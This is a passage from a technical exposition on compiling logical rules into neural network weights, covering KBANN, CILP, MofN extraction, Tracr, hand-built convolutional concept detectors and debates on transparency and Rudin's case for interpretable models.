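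The promoter network comes close to this failure. Suppose a sequence satisfies all the rules but matches as few of the alternative patterns as possible. With ω = 4 and the added weak links ignored, the minus-35 unit outputs about 0.92 and the minus-10 and conformation units 0.82 each. "Contact" then outputs 0.73 and "promoter" only 0.55. One more level of ANDs could produce a false negative.

Towell and Shavlik's argument that the translation is correct assumes inputs near 0 or 1. They chose ω = 4 because it worked well in their experiments, and they offer no separate remedy for fading. Fading matters less for KBANN than for a network with fixed weights, because training can strengthen a signal that has become too weak. Very steep units respond less to training, which is a reason not to start with a much larger ω.

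A designer who doesn't train can simply increase ω. Suppose that every true unit should output at least 1 − ε and every false one at most ε, at any depth. For gates with up to n inputs and midpoint thresholds, this works if

ω ≥ ln((1 − ε)/ε) / (½ − nε), where nε < ½

For n = 5 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 9.7. With ω = 10, a chain of five-input ANDs settles at about 0.99 and stays there as more levels are added.

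### CILP, a compiler with a proof

In 1999 Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha published CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming), a system that calculates a neural network's connection weights from a logic program, a set of rules such as "A if B and not C". Each rule gets a hidden unit that computes the AND of its conditions, and each conclusion gets an output unit that computes the OR of the rules that imply it.

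Outputs range from −1 to 1. CILP counts a value above a chosen limit A as true and one below −A as false. Let k be the largest number of conditions in any rule or of rules with the same conclusion, whichever is greater, and let β be the steepness of the sigmoid. The limit must satisfy A > (k − 1)/(k + 1), and the weight must satisfy

W ≥ (2/β) · ln((1 + A)/(1 − A)) / (k(A − 1) + A + 1)

The numerator is how far a unit's input must be from the threshold for its activation to reach A, and the denominator measures the gap between the weakest true case and the strongest false one. For k = 5, A = 0.9 and β = 1, the weight must be at least 4.21. Activations here range from −1 to 1, which is twice the range of 0 to 1 in KBANN, so this weight corresponds to ω ≈ 8.4 in KBANN, about double the value Towell and Shavlik used.

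Garcez and Zaverucha proved that one pass through such a network computes exactly the conclusions that follow in one step, under the program's rules, from any set of statements taken as true. Links from each output back to the input with the same name let the network repeat the step. For a class of programs that includes all those without circular definitions, repeated passes converge to the one set of true statements that the program defines. Values don't weaken along a chain of rules, because each pass pushes every value back above A or below −A.

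The proof applies to the network as compiled. CILP, like KBANN, then trains the network on examples, and the proof no longer applies once the weights change.

### What training does to the meaning of a unit

A unit that began as "minus-10" keeps its name during training, but backpropagation adjusts its weights only to reduce the error at the output. The links that started at zero can grow until the unit depends on inputs that no rule mentions. The first limitation of KBANN that Towell and Shavlik list is that people can no longer understand the concepts in the trained network.

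One remedy they discuss is a penalty for moving away from the compiled weights. If a weight changes by d, its penalty is proportional to d²/(1 + d²), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. A few large changes therefore add up to a smaller penalty than many moderate ones, which favours a network that differs from its rules in only a few places. They didn't use the penalty in their own experiments.

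Another remedy is to read new rules out of the trained network. The obvious way is to search each unit for every set of inputs that is sufficient to activate it, but the number of sets grows exponentially. Even a version with a cap on the search produced 322 rules for promoters. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noticed that many of these rules were fragments of a single k-of-n rule, which they call M-of-N. Their method, MofN, looks for such rules directly:

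1. Group the links into each unit by similar weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that cannot change whether the unit is active, or never do so on the training examples.
4. Retrain the biases alone, with a sigmoid at least five times as steep.
5. Write each unit as a rule with a threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify the rule to a plain count.

In one of their examples, a unit has three links with weights near 6.1 and four near 1.1. With any threshold between 10.5 and 12.2, two strong inputs are enough to activate the unit, but one is not enough even with all four weak inputs. The weak links therefore have no effect, and the rule is "2 of these 3". The steeper sigmoid in the fourth step also counteracts fading, since a steepness of 5 has the same effect as raising ω from 4 to 20.

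For promoters, MofN reduced a network of about 3,000 links to nine rules, with no significant loss of accuracy on unseen sequences. Most of these rules accept an imperfect match, as Ortega's loosened patterns do. They are harder to read than the original rules because several compare a weighted sum of matches with a threshold. The conformation rules disappeared, which shows that training can leave a compiled unit in the network without any real role.

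The extracted rules are much better at reproducing a network's correct answers than its mistakes. On the splice-junction training examples, the rules agreed with the network in 95% of the cases it classified correctly and 31% of those it got wrong. For promoters, they agreed with only 10% of the network's mistakes. Someone who used the rules to predict where the network will fail would therefore usually be misled.

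MofN also depends on the units' names remaining valid after training. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in the networks they examined, but they could not guarantee it. In tests on artificial problems, they damaged a known set of rules, compiled it into a network, trained the network and tried to recover the original rules. For a simple concept, MofN recovered the exact rules from four of five damaged versions. For a harder one, "exactly two of these six conditions", seven of 15 damaged versions gave networks that could not learn their training examples. An ordinary network with random starting weights could learn the same concept, so those seven sets of rules were a worse starting point than random weights.

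### Newer compilers

*KINS* (Magnini, Ciatto and Omicini, 2022) attaches compiled rules to an existing network as separate modules. One example is the rule for a flush in poker, which requires the first card's suit to equal the suit of each of the other four cards. KINS parses the rule into a tree and turns each operation into a unit. "Equals" becomes 1 − |x − y|, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and AND becomes the minimum of its inputs.

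The minimum avoids the fading that affects sums, since five conditions each true to degree 0.88 give 0.88. It can also be written with ReLU, as min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y) for non-negative inputs. However, only the weakest condition counts, so one failed part detector makes the whole AND false.

A designer can freeze the weights inside a KINS module or leave them trainable. The links from the module to the output are always trainable, as is the network around it. A frozen module therefore still computes its rule exactly, but training determines how much the rule affects the output and can reduce its effect to almost nothing.

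Thomson and Page (2023) instead use logic to describe which units to connect and which connections share a weight. They write these descriptions as clauses in *Neural Markov Prolog*, a language based on the logic programming language Prolog. For a convolutional layer, the programmer first defines a ten-by-ten grid of pixels and the relation "pixel (C, D) lies at offset (X, Y) from pixel (A, B)", with offsets of −1, 0 or 1 in each direction. A single clause then connects the hidden unit at (A, B) to every input pixel (C, D) for which this relation holds.

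The programmer also lists X and Y as "untethered", meaning each combination of their values gets its own weight. The nine offsets therefore have nine weights, which all positions in the grid share because A and B are not on the list. The clause generates 784 connections (units at the border have fewer neighbours) and yields an ordinary 3×3 filter. The variables A and B let the programmer write a pattern once and apply it everywhere, which KBANN's rules did not allow.

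But the clause doesn't specify what the filter detects. Training determines its nine weights, so Neural Markov Prolog compiles an architecture, not a concept definition.

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, sets every weight in a network. It compiles programs written in RASP into transformers, the type of network behind large language models. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One operation selects, for each position in a sequence, the other positions that matter to it, and another averages a value over the selected positions. Tracr implements these two operations with an attention layer, and calculations within a single position with a small feed-forward network.

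For example, Tracr can compile a short program that computes what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, a feed-forward layer writes 1 at every x and 0 elsewhere, and an attention layer then averages these numbers over all positions up to the current one. Each program variable has its own place in the list of numbers passed from layer to layer, so a person can look up its value at any point. Attention, like the sigmoid, is smooth, so its selection is never completely all-or-nothing. Tracr brings it close by multiplying the attention scores by a large constant, much as a larger ω does for a sigmoid gate.

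Tracr is meant to test interpretability methods on networks whose workings are already known, so its standard output has fixed weights and needs no training data. An optional step uses gradient descent to compress the variables into fewer dimensions, which loses the one-to-one correspondence. Tracr also has an easier starting point than an image classifier. The letter x reaches the network as a separate symbol with its own input, as DNA letters do in KBANN, so nobody has to define it in terms of pixels.

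## Building a concept recogniser layer by layer

The input to an image classifier is pixels, so its first layer has to produce the true-or-false statements that a rule can combine. The vertical-stroke filter from the letter L example already does this:

```
-1  1 -1
-1  1 -1      bias -2
-1  1 -1
```

The filter is an AND of nine conditions, which require ink on three pixels and paper on the other six. With n = 9 conditions, m = 6 of them negated, the bias formula m − n + 1 gives −2. An exact match has a sum of 3 and an output of 1. Each wrong pixel lowers the sum by 1, whether ink is missing from the bar or lies beside it, so a single error reduces the output to 0. Rotating the weights by 90 degrees gives a horizontal-bar detector with the same bias.

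The recipe works for any small pattern. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2018) uses it to turn cellular automata into convolutional networks. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on the cells around it. A 3×3 neighbourhood of zeros and ones has 512 possible patterns, and each pattern that should produce a 1 gets its own filter. The filter has weights of 1 on the pattern's L ones, negative weights on its zeros, and a bias of −(L − 1).

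Gilpin uses large negative weights, below −9, although −1 would be enough for cells that are exactly 0 or 1. In a photograph, if the six background pixels of a bar are 2% grey, weights of −1 lower the sum by a harmless 0.12, but weights of −10 lower it by 1.2, and the detector misses a perfect bar. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes a similar two-layer construction that represents each cell by two numbers, one for each state. A filter then needs no negative weights, because it can count how many of the nine cells match and subtract 8.

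A rule with a simple structure does not need a filter for every accepted pattern. In the Game of Life, a cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is alive. Of the 512 patterns, 140 lead to a live cell, so the general recipe needs 140 filters. Gilpin also gives a network with only five filters in its first layer. One copies the centre cell, and the other four count the live neighbours, with biases from −1 to −4. Two units in the next layer combine these values, and the sum of their outputs is the cell's next state.

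### Tolerance for faint and imperfect parts

If the ink of a bar is only 60% dark, each pixel has the value 0.6 and the sum is 1.8. The bias takes this below zero, so the detector misses a clearly visible bar. With a bias of −1.5, the output is 0.3 and the detector finds it. But a full-contrast bar with one stray pixel beside it, or with one pixel missing, has a sum of 2 and now gives an output of 0.5, which is higher than the output for the faint but perfect bar.

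No bias solves this. A perfect bar at contrast c sums to 3c, and a full-contrast bar with one wrong pixel sums to 2. If c is ⅔ or less, any bias that accepts the faint bar also accepts the faulty one.

One remedy is to clean the pixels before the filter sums them. The steep capped unit ReLU(3x − 1) − ReLU(3x − 2) turns 0.6 into 0.8. The faint bar then sums to 2.4, enough to overcome the original bias of −2, while the bar with a stray pixel still gives 0. *Analytical Calculation of Weights Convolutional Neural Network* uses a cruder version in its digit recogniser, setting every pixel above 127 to 255 and the rest to 0. Both methods rely on fixed thresholds for how dark ink is, so a bar at 30% contrast disappears, and deeply shadowed paper in a photograph may count as ink.

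Another remedy deals with shadow or haze that changes all nine pixels by the same amount g. The bar detector's weights add up to −3, so the haze changes the weighted sum by −3g. If the six negative weights are −½ instead of −1, the weights add up to zero and uniform haze has no effect. However, a stray pixel then lowers the sum by only ½, so the bias has to be −2.5 to reject it, and the detector misses any bar below 83% contrast.

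A designer can also decide which errors to tolerate. The *hit-or-miss transform* is a classical technique that matches an object and its background at the same time. *Extending the Morphological Hit-or-Miss Transform to Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes it as dividing a template's pixels into those that must be foreground, those that must be background, and those that don't matter. In a convolutional filter, a pixel that doesn't matter has a weight of zero. For example, ignoring the four corners of the window leaves five conditions, three for ink and two for paper, and the bias is again −2. This filter accepts 16 patterns, all of which contain the whole bar. With its bias raised to −1.5, the original filter accepts ten patterns, the exact one and nine with a single error, and three of those nine have a broken bar.

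For larger parts, a bias in absolute units is hard to set because the full score depends on the number of bright pixels. *Analytical Calculation of Weights Convolutional Neural Network* therefore expresses the bias as a percentage of the full score. Its filters copy 5×5 patches from sample digits, with weights of 1 on bright pixels and −1 on dark ones. In the worked example, six of the 25 pixels are bright, so the full score is 6, and the bias is 40% of that. The detector fires when the sum is above 2.4, so it tolerates any three wrong pixels, or a drop in contrast to just over 40%, but not both.

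### Arrangement as the position of a weight

The next layer combines parts. A simple concept for it is a "stand", a vertical bar above a horizontal one:

```
0 1 0
0 1 0
0 1 0
0 0 0
1 1 1
0 0 0
```

In a 12×12 image, the two bar detectors produce feature maps of 10×10, here called V and H. If V is 1 at row i and column j, a stand requires H to be 1 three rows further down in the same column. A filter four rows tall and one column wide can test this:

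S(i, j) = ReLU( V(i, j) + H(i + 3, j) − 1 )

The filter has eight weights, four for each map. The weights at the top of V and the bottom of H are 1, and the other six are 0. The position of the second 1 alone encodes the relation "three rows below". Moving that 1 up, down or sideways changes the relation without changing the amount of computation. Because the filter slides over the maps, it detects a stand anywhere the whole shape fits in the image.

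Real objects are less exact, and the base might be anywhere from three to five rows below the bar. Simply adding weights of 1 at the two extra offsets doesn't work. Two horizontal bars, one at offset 3 and one at offset 5, would then give 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 with no vertical bar above them. A weight of 3 on V and a bias of −3 prevent this, because the three horizontal positions together can never exceed 3:

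S(i, j) = ReLU( 3V(i, j) + H(i + 3, j) + H(i + 4, j) + H(i + 5, j) − 3 )

A stand gives 1, but a vertical bar with two bases gives 2, so the output needs a cap. The designer can also take the maximum of H over the three offsets and then apply the original AND.

Pooling the maps before this test reduces computation but makes the distance less precise. After ordinary 2×2 max pooling, two responses three rows apart end up one or two blocks apart, depending on where they fall on the grid of blocks. A filter that must not miss any stand has to accept both cases. But responses one block apart can come from parts one to three rows apart, and responses two blocks apart from parts three to five rows apart, so the test for "three rows below" can now accept parts anywhere from one to five rows below.

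*Analytical Calculation of Weights Convolutional Neural Network* goes much further in this direction. In its second layer, the weights for each part are a 5×5 block of ones if the sample image has that part there and a block of zeros if it doesn't. The bias is zero because the percentage formula gave values so large that useful responses vanished. A unit responds when any one of its parts appears anywhere in the block. Its output is evidence for an arrangement of parts, but the unit can respond without that arrangement, and later layers must distinguish the classes by comparing the totals.

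### Absence

A stand with a second horizontal bar on top looks like a capital I. To exclude it, the designer adds a negative weight at the place where the extra bar would be:

S(i, j) = ReLU( V(i, j) + H(i + 3, j) − H(i − 3, j) − 1 )

There are now three conditions, one of them negated, so the formula m − n + 1 again gives −1. The output is 1 for a stand and 0 for a capital I.

The negated condition is true whenever the detector doesn't respond, even if the bar is there. If the top bar of a capital I has only 60% contrast, the strict horizontal detector outputs 0 and the network classifies the image as a stand. Detectors should therefore be lenient when they feed a negative weight and strict when they feed a positive one. A rule that uses the same part in both roles may need two detectors with different biases for that part.

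The image border causes a similar problem. The filter is now seven rows tall, so it cannot test a stand that begins in the top three rows of the image, because any top bar would lie outside the image. Padding the maps with zeros lets the network find these stands, but also makes it treat everything beyond the border as empty. If the edge of a photograph cuts off the top of a capital I, the network then counts the lower part as a stand.

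### "Somewhere in the image"

The seven-row filter fits into the 10×10 maps at 40 positions. Global max pooling keeps the largest of the 40 outputs, which is 1 if there is a stand at any position. In logic, this is the quantifier "there exists". *Neural Logic Machines* (2019) describes a trainable network for logical reasoning that also computes "there exists" as a maximum over objects, and "for all" as a minimum.

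Convolutional networks have no standard layer for the minimum, but they can check that "every vertical bar has a base" with a maximum, because the statement means "no vertical bar lacks a base". The filter ReLU(V(i, j) − H(i + 3, j)) responds to vertical bars without a base. Global max pooling detects whether any exist, and subtracting its output from 1 gives the value of the original statement.

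Because a maximum depends on a single position, one false detection can decide the output. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49,284 positions for a 3×3 filter. If a detector wrongly fires at one position in 100,000, and these errors are independent, about 39% of images without the part will seem to contain it. "For all" has a similar weakness when it is computed as a minimum, because one low value can decide the result. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) gives the example of a rule that all ravens are black, where a single raven covered in red paint determines the truth value of the whole rule.

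A maximum also can't count. "There is a wheel and there is a wheel" is true of a unicycle, since one wheel satisfies both conditions. To require two wheels, a definition can place them at an offset from each other, as with the two parts of the stand. Otherwise the network has to add up the responses over all positions instead of taking the maximum, and then each object must produce exactly one response. The strict bar detector does this for a bar three pixels long. With a bias of −1.5 it responds to the same bar three times, with 1.5 at the right position and 0.5 one row above and one row below. A further filter can subtract the neighbouring responses:

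ReLU( V(i, j) − V(i − 1, j) − V(i + 1, j) )

This leaves 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the right position and 0 at the other two. But a line four or more pixels long produces several neighbouring responses of 1.5, which cancel each other completely, so the network would count no bars.

### Shift, size and rotation

Weight sharing makes the detector independent of position only for shifts of whole pixels. A thin bar that falls halfway between two columns becomes two columns of 0.5, and the positive and negative weights cancel. A sideways shift by a fraction s of a pixel gives the sum 3(1 − s) − 3s = 3 − 6s. With a bias of −2, the detector responds only if the sum exceeds 2, so the shift must be less than a sixth of a pixel. The table gives the highest sum that the vertical-bar filter reaches anywhere on each changed bar.

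| Change to a bar three pixels long | Highest sum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | none needed |
| Shifted by whole pixels | 3 | none needed |
| Shifted sideways by half a pixel | 0 | an extra filter, four columns wide |
| Doubled in length and width | 0 | one filter for each size |
| Rotated by 45° | 1 | one filter for each angle |
| Reduced to 60% contrast | 1.8 | cleaned pixels or a weaker bias |

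The extra filter for half-pixel shifts has two positive columns in the middle. It gives the blurred thin bar the full sum of 3, but it gives 6 to a full-contrast bar two pixels wide, so it also responds to thick bars.

Even when the width stays the same, the 3×3 detector also responds to bars that are too long. It matches a line five pixels long perfectly at three positions, because its window doesn't include the pixels just beyond the ends of a three-pixel bar. A detector for a bar of exactly three pixels needs a window five rows tall, with negative weights above and below the bar, and each additional length needs its own filter.

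Larger parts need filters at more angles. When a line L pixels long turns about its middle by 1/L radians, its ends move by about half a pixel, which is roughly as much as a thin template can tolerate. Spacing the filters 2/L radians apart keeps every line within 1/L radians of a filter, so covering half a turn takes πL/2 filters, or about five for a bar of three pixels and 63 for one of 40.

Covering five sizes, four angles and two alignments takes 40 filters for a single part. A designer can combine their outputs with an OR, so that the next layer receives one map for "bar at any angle", but this discards the angle. A post leaning to the left above a base leaning to the right would then count as a stand. To require that both parts lean the same way, the designer has to keep the angles separate and write one second-layer filter for each, with offsets rotated to match. The designer can instead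 run one network on shrunken and rotated copies of the image, which avoids the extra filters but not the extra computation.

In *The Internal State of a CNN-like Classifier*, Gee (2024) used a single part, the corner, to tell triangles from squares in black-and-white images of 210 by 210 pixels. The shapes were rotated and varied slightly in size. Gee took a picture of one corner as a template, made 360 copies at different angles, and kept the best match at each pixel. Gee then divided the image into a three-by-three grid and took the highest value in each cell. An evolutionary algorithm used 200 training images to search for a rule that classified the shapes from these nine numbers.

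The classifier was correct on all unseen test images, but its rule had little to do with corners. It labelled a shape a triangle if the middle cell had any fairly good match. This worked because the middle of a square is usually empty, while an edge of a triangle usually crosses the middle cell. The algorithm found a rule about corners only when Gee withheld that cell. The new rule labelled a shape a triangle if one of the three top cells contained a very strong match. A rule learned on top of hand-set part detectors therefore may not use the parts as intended. Gee also concedes that the approach doesn't scale to complicated, noisy features.

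### A complete hand-built network

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built an image classifier in which every weight follows from a written definition. To grade attribution methods, which score how much each input pixel contributed to a network's output, they needed to know exactly why the network produced each output. They argue that a trained network is unsuitable because it may rely on quirks of its training images, such as the background, and that setting the weights by hand is simpler than designing a training set without quirks.

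The designers also chose the images, which removes most of the difficulties with shift, size and rotation. Each image is 18×18 pixels, divided into a three-by-three grid of cells. Each cell has 6×6 pixels in red, green and blue and may contain one *concept*. A concept has four positions of 3×3 pixels, and each position may hold one of twelve fixed patterns, the *concept parts*, in any of the three colours. For the tests, the designers doubled the image's width and height by placing each pixel in one corner of a 2×2 block, and a max-pooling layer reverses this.

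Every concept definition has the same form:

(± (P ∘ P)) ∘ (± (P ∘ P))

Each P is a statement such as "part 7 is at the top left in red", or the constant "true" if a slot isn't needed. Each ∘ is AND or OR, and each ± either negates its bracket or leaves it alone. The network knows five concepts:

| Concept | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0 | (part 7 top left AND part 10 top right) OR (part 4 bottom left AND part 1 bottom right), all in red |
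| 1 | (part 6 top left AND part 9 top right) AND (part 3 bottom left AND part 0 bottom right), all in red |
| 2 | (part 7 top left OR part 10 top right, in green) AND (part 4 bottom left AND part 1 bottom right, in blue) |
| 3 | part 8 top left AND part 11 top right, both in green |
| 4 | (part 8 top left OR part 11 top right) AND NOT (part 8 top left AND part 11 top right), all in green |

Concept 4 is an exclusive or. Four convolutional layers evaluate the form from the inside out, and each unit has a ReLU clipped at 1:

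| Layer | What it computes | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | whether a part is present | a template for the part | −1 |
| 2 | the AND or OR inside each bracket | 1 and 1 | −1 for AND, 0 for OR |
| 3 | the bracket or its negation | 1, or −1 to negate | 0, or 1 to negate |
| 4 | the AND or OR between the brackets | 1 and 1 | −1 for AND, 0 for OR |

The paper's description of the second layer gives a bias of 0 for both AND and OR, which looks like a slip. In the classifier that follows these layers, AND has a bias of −1, and it needs the same bias here. With a bias of 0, a clipped unit with two weights of 1 computes OR, so both brackets of concept 4 would compute "part 8 or part 11". The third layer would then negate one of them, and exactly one bracket would be 1 in every cell. If the last layer also had a bias of 0, the network would find concept 4 in every cell, even a blank one.

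The part detectors are less tidy than the bar filter, and deliberately so. Each part has a top or bottom row with the pixels ½, 1, ½, where the weights are 1, 0, −1. It also has two black pixels at the left or right, where the weights are 1 and −1. On an intact part these five pixels add nothing to the sum. Brandt and colleagues included them as noise, to make the weights more like those of a trained network. The other four pixels have to contribute 2, so that the bias of −1 leaves an output of 1. An invented part that fits this description could look like this:

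```
pixels           weights
½  1  ½           1  0 -1
0  1  0           1  1 -1
0  0  1          -1 -1  1
```

The two ½s cancel, the two bright pixels at the lower right add 2, and the output is 1. The detector can also accept an inexact match. If one of those bright pixels is missing and there is stray ink on the first pixel of the middle row, the sum is still 2. This mistake never occurs in the tests because the test images contain no damaged parts.

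The second layer's weights also encode position. For the first bracket of concept 4, the filter has a 1 at the top left of the map for part 8 and a 1 at the top right of the map for part 11, both shown in green. The table shows how concept 4 is processed through the network for each combination of the two parts.

| Part 8 top left | Part 11 top right | Layer 2: OR | Layer 2: AND | Layer 3: NOT AND | Layer 4: concept 4 |
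|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, for instance, the pixels of part 8 sum to 2, and the bias reduces this to 1. The empty position on the right gives 0 − 1, which the ReLU sets to 0. The OR is 1 + 0 = 1, and the AND is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The third layer keeps the OR value of 1 and changes the AND value to −0 + 1 = 1. The last layer computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the concept is present.

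The classifier on top uses the same form with concepts in place of parts. Its input is the presence of each of the five concepts in each of the nine cells, 45 numbers in all. Three fully connected layers evaluate the brackets, the negations and the final AND or OR, with the same weights and biases. Numbering the cells from 0 at the top left, the five classes are:

- class 0: the concept is in cell 0
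- class 1: it is in cell 3
- class 2: it is in cells 1 and 2
- class 3: it is in exactly one of cells 1 and 2
- class 4: it is in none of cells 0 to 3

"The concept" means one of the five concepts, each of which has its own network. Suppose the image traced above has concept 4 in cell 0 and nothing else. The unit for class 0 passes on the value for cell 0 through weights of 1 and biases of 0, so it outputs 1. For class 4, the bracket "cell 0 or cell 1" is 1, so its negation is 0. The other negated bracket is 1, so the final AND gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

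An image with the concept in both cell 0 and cell 3 would belong to two classes, so Brandt and colleagues built test images that belong to only one, 16 for each class. The networks had a loss of 0.0000 on these images. Since the images come from the same definitions as the weights, this result confirms that the compilation is correct, but it doesn't show how the networks would perform on photographs. *BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented at a conference in August 2026, extends the approach to a hand-designed vision transformer, an image classifier that uses attention instead of convolution.

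The network has very little tolerance for faint images. If an intact part has a sum of exactly 2 at full contrast, each detector outputs 2c − 1 at contrast c. An AND of two such parts gives 4c − 3. Concept 1 needs four parts and gives 8c − 7, which reaches zero at 87.5% contrast. Class 2 needs two of these concepts and gives 16c − 15, which reaches zero at about 94%. Each level of AND doubles the shortfall from 1, unless a steep capped unit cleans the part detectors' outputs first.

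### Definitions that don't fit the form

The four-slot form covers more than it seems to. Exclusive or fits, as concept 4 shows, and so does a relation within one cell. "Part A is directly to the left of part B" is true if the two occupy the top row or the bottom row, which takes exactly four slots:

(A top left AND B top right) OR (A bottom left AND B bottom right)

Many simple definitions don't fit this form. It allows at most four parts, which rules out a concept with five required parts, but some rules over three or four parts fail as well. Negation applies only to a whole bracket, so "A and B, but neither C nor D" fits, but "A, B and C, but not D" doesn't. Its second bracket would have to compute "C and not D", and a bracket can compute only AND, OR or their negations.

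"At least two of A, B and C" doesn't fit the form either. If AND joins the two brackets, each bracket must be true whenever any two of the parts are present, so a bracket about A and B has to be "A or B". The closest rule is then "(A or B) and (B or C)", which wrongly accepts B alone. If OR joins the brackets, the closest rule is "(A and B) or (B and C)", which wrongly rejects A and C together. A single k-of-n unit could compute the rule, but the form doesn't allow one.

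The form also fixes each concept's position, so a class for "the concept is in any cell" would need nine slots, one for each cell, whereas the stand recogniser needs only a global maximum. A class for "one concept directly to the left of another" would need twelve slots, two for each of the six possible places in the grid.

More layers and longer brackets would remove all these limits, but they would not help with definitions that compare quantities, such as "taller than it is wide" or "two parts of the same colour, whatever the colour". The network has no variables for height or colour, so a designer would have to build separate filters for every acceptable size or colour.

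## What "transparent by design" means and what fixed weights guarantee

A model is *transparent by design* if a person can read its own parts as its reasons, without a separate explanation method. How much "reading" this requires is a matter of definition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three senses of transparency:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take an input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
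- *Decomposability*: every input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the learning algorithm, for example well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

Researchers still sort models this way. For instance, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

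The stand recogniser, which looks for a vertical bar above a horizontal one, is small enough to test against all three. It has 29 weights and biases: two 3×3 filters with a bias each, and a second-layer filter with eight weights and a bias. But one 12×12 image takes 2,360 multiplications, which would take more than three hours by hand at five seconds each. Lipton noted that a model's size and the work of running it can differ widely. A large decision tree may need only a short pass from root to leaf, while a convolutional network reuses a small number of weights many times. A person can work through one window of the image in about two minutes and rely on the other 69 working the same way.

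The recogniser is also decomposable, because each number stands for a condition on the image. It seems a network can be simulatable without being decomposable. Anyone can run a trained network of ten weights with pencil and paper, but a weight of −0.37 in it may have no meaning of its own. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), however, any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Simulatability and decomposability also need different tests. In the survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), people picked a formula's output from several choices and, separately, answered questions about its behaviour as one variable changed.

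A compiled network gets its weights from a compiler instead of a learning algorithm, and the compiler always turns the same rule into the same weights. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines the third sense of transparency as understanding the procedure that produces the output, and the recogniser meets that definition too. If a language model wrote the weights, perhaps nobody knows how it arrived at them, but people can still check them.

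A *post-hoc* explanation gives information about a finished model's decisions without necessarily showing how the model works. Examples are a written justification, a list of similar cases, or a heat map of important pixels. Lipton pointed out that people explain their own decisions only in this way. Post-hoc explanation doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model stays the same, but the explanation can be plausible and wrong. Building the explanation into a trained network doesn't fully remove this risk. Ji and colleagues warn that a layer designed to hold each feature's contribution can still encode spurious correlations unless training constrains it.

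### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and others who make serious decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Much of the argument concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It has five premises:

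1. **Interpretability need not cost accuracy.** On tables of meaningful data, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offences predict arrests about as accurately.
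2. **Explanations of a black box are not faithful to it.** A completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and even perfect agreement doesn't show that it uses the same features. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the formula could use race even if COMPAS does not.
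3. **Explanations leave out too much.** A heat map shows where a network responds to an image but not what it does with that region. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical.
4. **People cannot easily combine a black box with outside information.** COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot correct for it.
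5. **Complicated models invite mistakes in use.** If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error.

Rudin also expects good interpretable models to exist because limited data often allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough set of these, which Rudin calls the *Rashomon set*, probably includes an interpretable one. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain serious decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that this requirement would rule out nearly all black boxes for these decisions.

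The first premise is much weaker for images, whose raw inputs are pixels rather than meaningful columns. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and that using few pixels doesn't make a model interpretable. As an alternative, Rudin describes a trained network that compares parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. But Satkiewicz (2024) objects in *Towards White Box Deep Learning* that such designs still use a black-box network to turn the image into features. A person can see which stored head the network matched but not why it scored the two as similar.

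The Rashomon argument doesn't fill this gap, because it gives reason to expect an interpretable model only where the Rashomon set is large, and it offers no method for finding one. Two years earlier, Lipton raised the broader concern that demanding transparency could exclude every model able to match people on complex tasks. A transparent medical model might win doctors' trust sooner but delay better care.

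Rudin's second and third premises favour compiled networks, which need no separate explanation. But the argument does not support setting weights by hand. Rudin wants models that look handmade but that an algorithm has fitted to data, and describes a collaborator who spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before an optimiser helped. Handmade models are also not always open to inspection. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable, but the company has not published the model.

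### Five properties of fixed weights

Each of the stand recogniser's 29 numbers has a stated purpose, which is to set a requirement on the image, mark a place that doesn't matter, or set how strict a filter is. A number may still not match its purpose, as with the bias of 0 that Brandt and colleagues give for AND in one layer, but a reader can find such an error by calculation because the purpose is stated.

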